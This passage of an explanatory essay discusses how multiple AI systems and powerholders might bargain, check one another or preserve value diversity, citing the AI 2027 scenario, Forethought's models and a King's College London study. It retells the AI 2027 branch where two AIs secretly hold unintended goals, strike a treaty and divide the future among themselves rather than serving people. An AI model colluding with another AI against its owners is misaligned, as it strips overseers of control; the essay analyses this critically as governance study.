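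The forecasts will match only if the AIs have the same information. A state with a secret weapon expects to do better than its rival's AI predicts, and it may not be able to prove that the weapon exists without making it less useful. Two copies of the same model, given different secrets, could predict different winners.

Similar AIs can also fail to agree because they bargain in the same way. Suppose two copies must each name a share of 100, and get what they ask for only if the total is no more than 100. If both bargain hard and ask for 60, they get nothing. Copies that recognised this would both ask for 50. That choice is easy when their owners are in equal positions, but harder when one owner has 14 times the computing power and thinks it deserves more.

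Even a deal that suits both sides today may not last. If one power expects its AI to be far ahead next year, its rival has little reason to believe that power's promise not to use the advantage. An agreement about AI therefore needs some way to stop either side from breaking it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines one way to end an AI arms race. An American company has the most advanced AI, and a Chinese rival is somewhat behind. The two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty to design a new AI together that will keep the peace and serve both countries. Each side replaces its own systems with this one, so that neither can resume the race.

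In the version of the story where the race never slows down, both AIs secretly have goals that nobody intended. They divide the future between themselves according to their power, and the new AI serves them instead of people. The story is fiction, so it can't show that such a treaty is likely, but it does show why easy agreement between AIs can be bad for their owners. The two AIs can reach a deal without being equal or sharing values, as long as each gains more from it than from fighting.

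The treaty also removes much of the variety by replacing two rival systems with one, so any flaw in that system affects both countries. If the people checking the system rely on the AIs that designed it, they may have no independent way to find such a flaw.

### Keeping different values

How much variety a good future needs is a separate question from how much would survive. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* addresses the first question, focusing on the values of whoever holds power after AI becomes far more capable than people. It assumes that these powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do today, and examines what number of powerholders would lead to the best future.

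One benefit of larger numbers is a better chance of including somebody unusually good. Forethought calls a person who is strongly committed to the right values, whatever those turn out to be, a bodhisattva. Most people might be content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies, so a single bodhisattva could put those galaxies to excellent use. Rivals with incompatible plans would compete for them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the bodhisattvas get

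*B*/(*B* + *R*)

of the distant resources. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. With a single ruler, there is almost no chance of having one. With 10,000 powerholders, the chance is 63%.

Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a dollar spent on a shared project only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private one. No powerholder would pay for the shared project on their own. But if more than 1,000 powerholders each agree to pay a dollar, each gets more than a dollar's worth of benefit in return. This works only if they can make and enforce such a large agreement.

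Powerholders may also correct one another's thinking, whereas a lone dictator might hear only from flatterers, including AIs. Forethought thinks 10 to 100 powerholders would be enough to get most of this benefit. Larger numbers would help mainly by including people with rare moral ideas that others might come to share.

Based on these considerations and the dangers of variety, Forethought's models suggest that the best number is between 10,000 and a million. This is a very rough guess. For instance, the estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, which would favour larger numbers.

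In practice, small groups would have less variety than the model assumes. The staff of an AI company that seized power would probably have more in common than the same number of strangers. Depending on how each state makes decisions, ten states could reflect the different values of millions of people or the similar values of just ten rulers.

Rivals with different values may still adopt similar strategies. A state that wants to spread a religion and a state that wants to plant forests can both use money, chips and security, so they may compete for them in the same way for decades. Money, chips and security are the kind of flexible influence that Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on. The two states' different values would show mostly when they started to use what they had gained to pursue their own goals.

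### Different AI systems that check one another

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a paper in which Hector Zenil and colleagues argue mathematically that any AI powerful enough to count as generally intelligent will sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted. They conclude that perfect alignment is impossible. They propose preserving what they call agentic neurodivergence, a mixture of AIs with different goals and methods that compete, cooperate and restrain one another. If one began to cause harm, others could counterbalance it.

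To test this, the researchers gave AIs roles that put human welfare first, put the environment first or had no particular values. They then asked provocative ethical questions and tried to push the AIs towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push towards harmful positions, but the same resistance would make them hard to correct if they were already wrong. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

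If AIs are easily influenced by each other, three that are right can correct one that is wrong, but the one that is wrong could also win over the other three if it is persistent. The experiment tested what AIs say in conversation, not whether they could stop a powerful rival from seizing a power grid.

Assigning different roles to copies of an AI also adds little variety. A copy playing an environmentalist and one playing a humanitarian may argue about forests but share a blind spot about missiles. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies with different human personas still agreed too often when they were supposed to differ.

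Making each AI safer can be better than relying on variety among AIs, even if no one can guarantee that an AI is safe. Airlines do better to make each aeroplane safer than to rely on variety among them, although no engineer can guarantee that an aeroplane will never crash. Developers can do both, by making each AI as safe as they can and using different AIs to check it.

The proposal also requires that no single AI becomes dominant. Something has to enforce that, especially if one developer has far more computing power than the rest. The other AIs could enforce it together if they had enough combined power and noticed the danger in time. A government could also enforce it, but it would then be the strongest power, and the safety of the arrangement would depend on how it behaved.

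### When one destroyer is enough

Differences between systems are most dangerous when a single failure would be a catastrophe, and so are differences in values. Forethought therefore adds destroyers to its model, powerholders who might want to wipe out everything of value or might risk doing so to extort concessions. In the model, the future is worth nothing if even one powerholder is a destroyer.

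The effect depends on how rare destroyers are. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer. The table shows the expected share of the best possible future.

| Powerholders | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | less than 0.01% |

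Adding powerholders helps at first because one of them might be a bodhisattva, but after that it mostly raises the chance of including a destroyer. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. With that range, outcomes in its model are best with about 10,000 powerholders.

This risk would hardly change if there were ten great powers instead of two, as long as each had only one decision-maker. It would be much greater if the means of destruction spread to ordinary people. If an open-weight model could help anyone design a deadly virus, everyone who could run it would count as a powerholder, and there could easily be ten million of them.

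Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one actor could destroy so much alone, because others would probably see the danger coming. Defenders would have the same AI and greatly outnumber the destroyers. But larger numbers help only if a defence exists and defenders can prepare it in time, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. For example, vaccines take longer to distribute than viruses take to spread, even when both sides have equal intelligence.

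Powers could reduce the risk without giving up their different values by agreeing to rule out particular strategies. Forethought's example is a rule that nobody may leave the solar system without first making a verifiable commitment not to destroy what everyone else values. States could make similar rules about viruses or about attacks on one another's nuclear command systems. Their strategies would become more alike in those respects, but they could still disagree about everything else.
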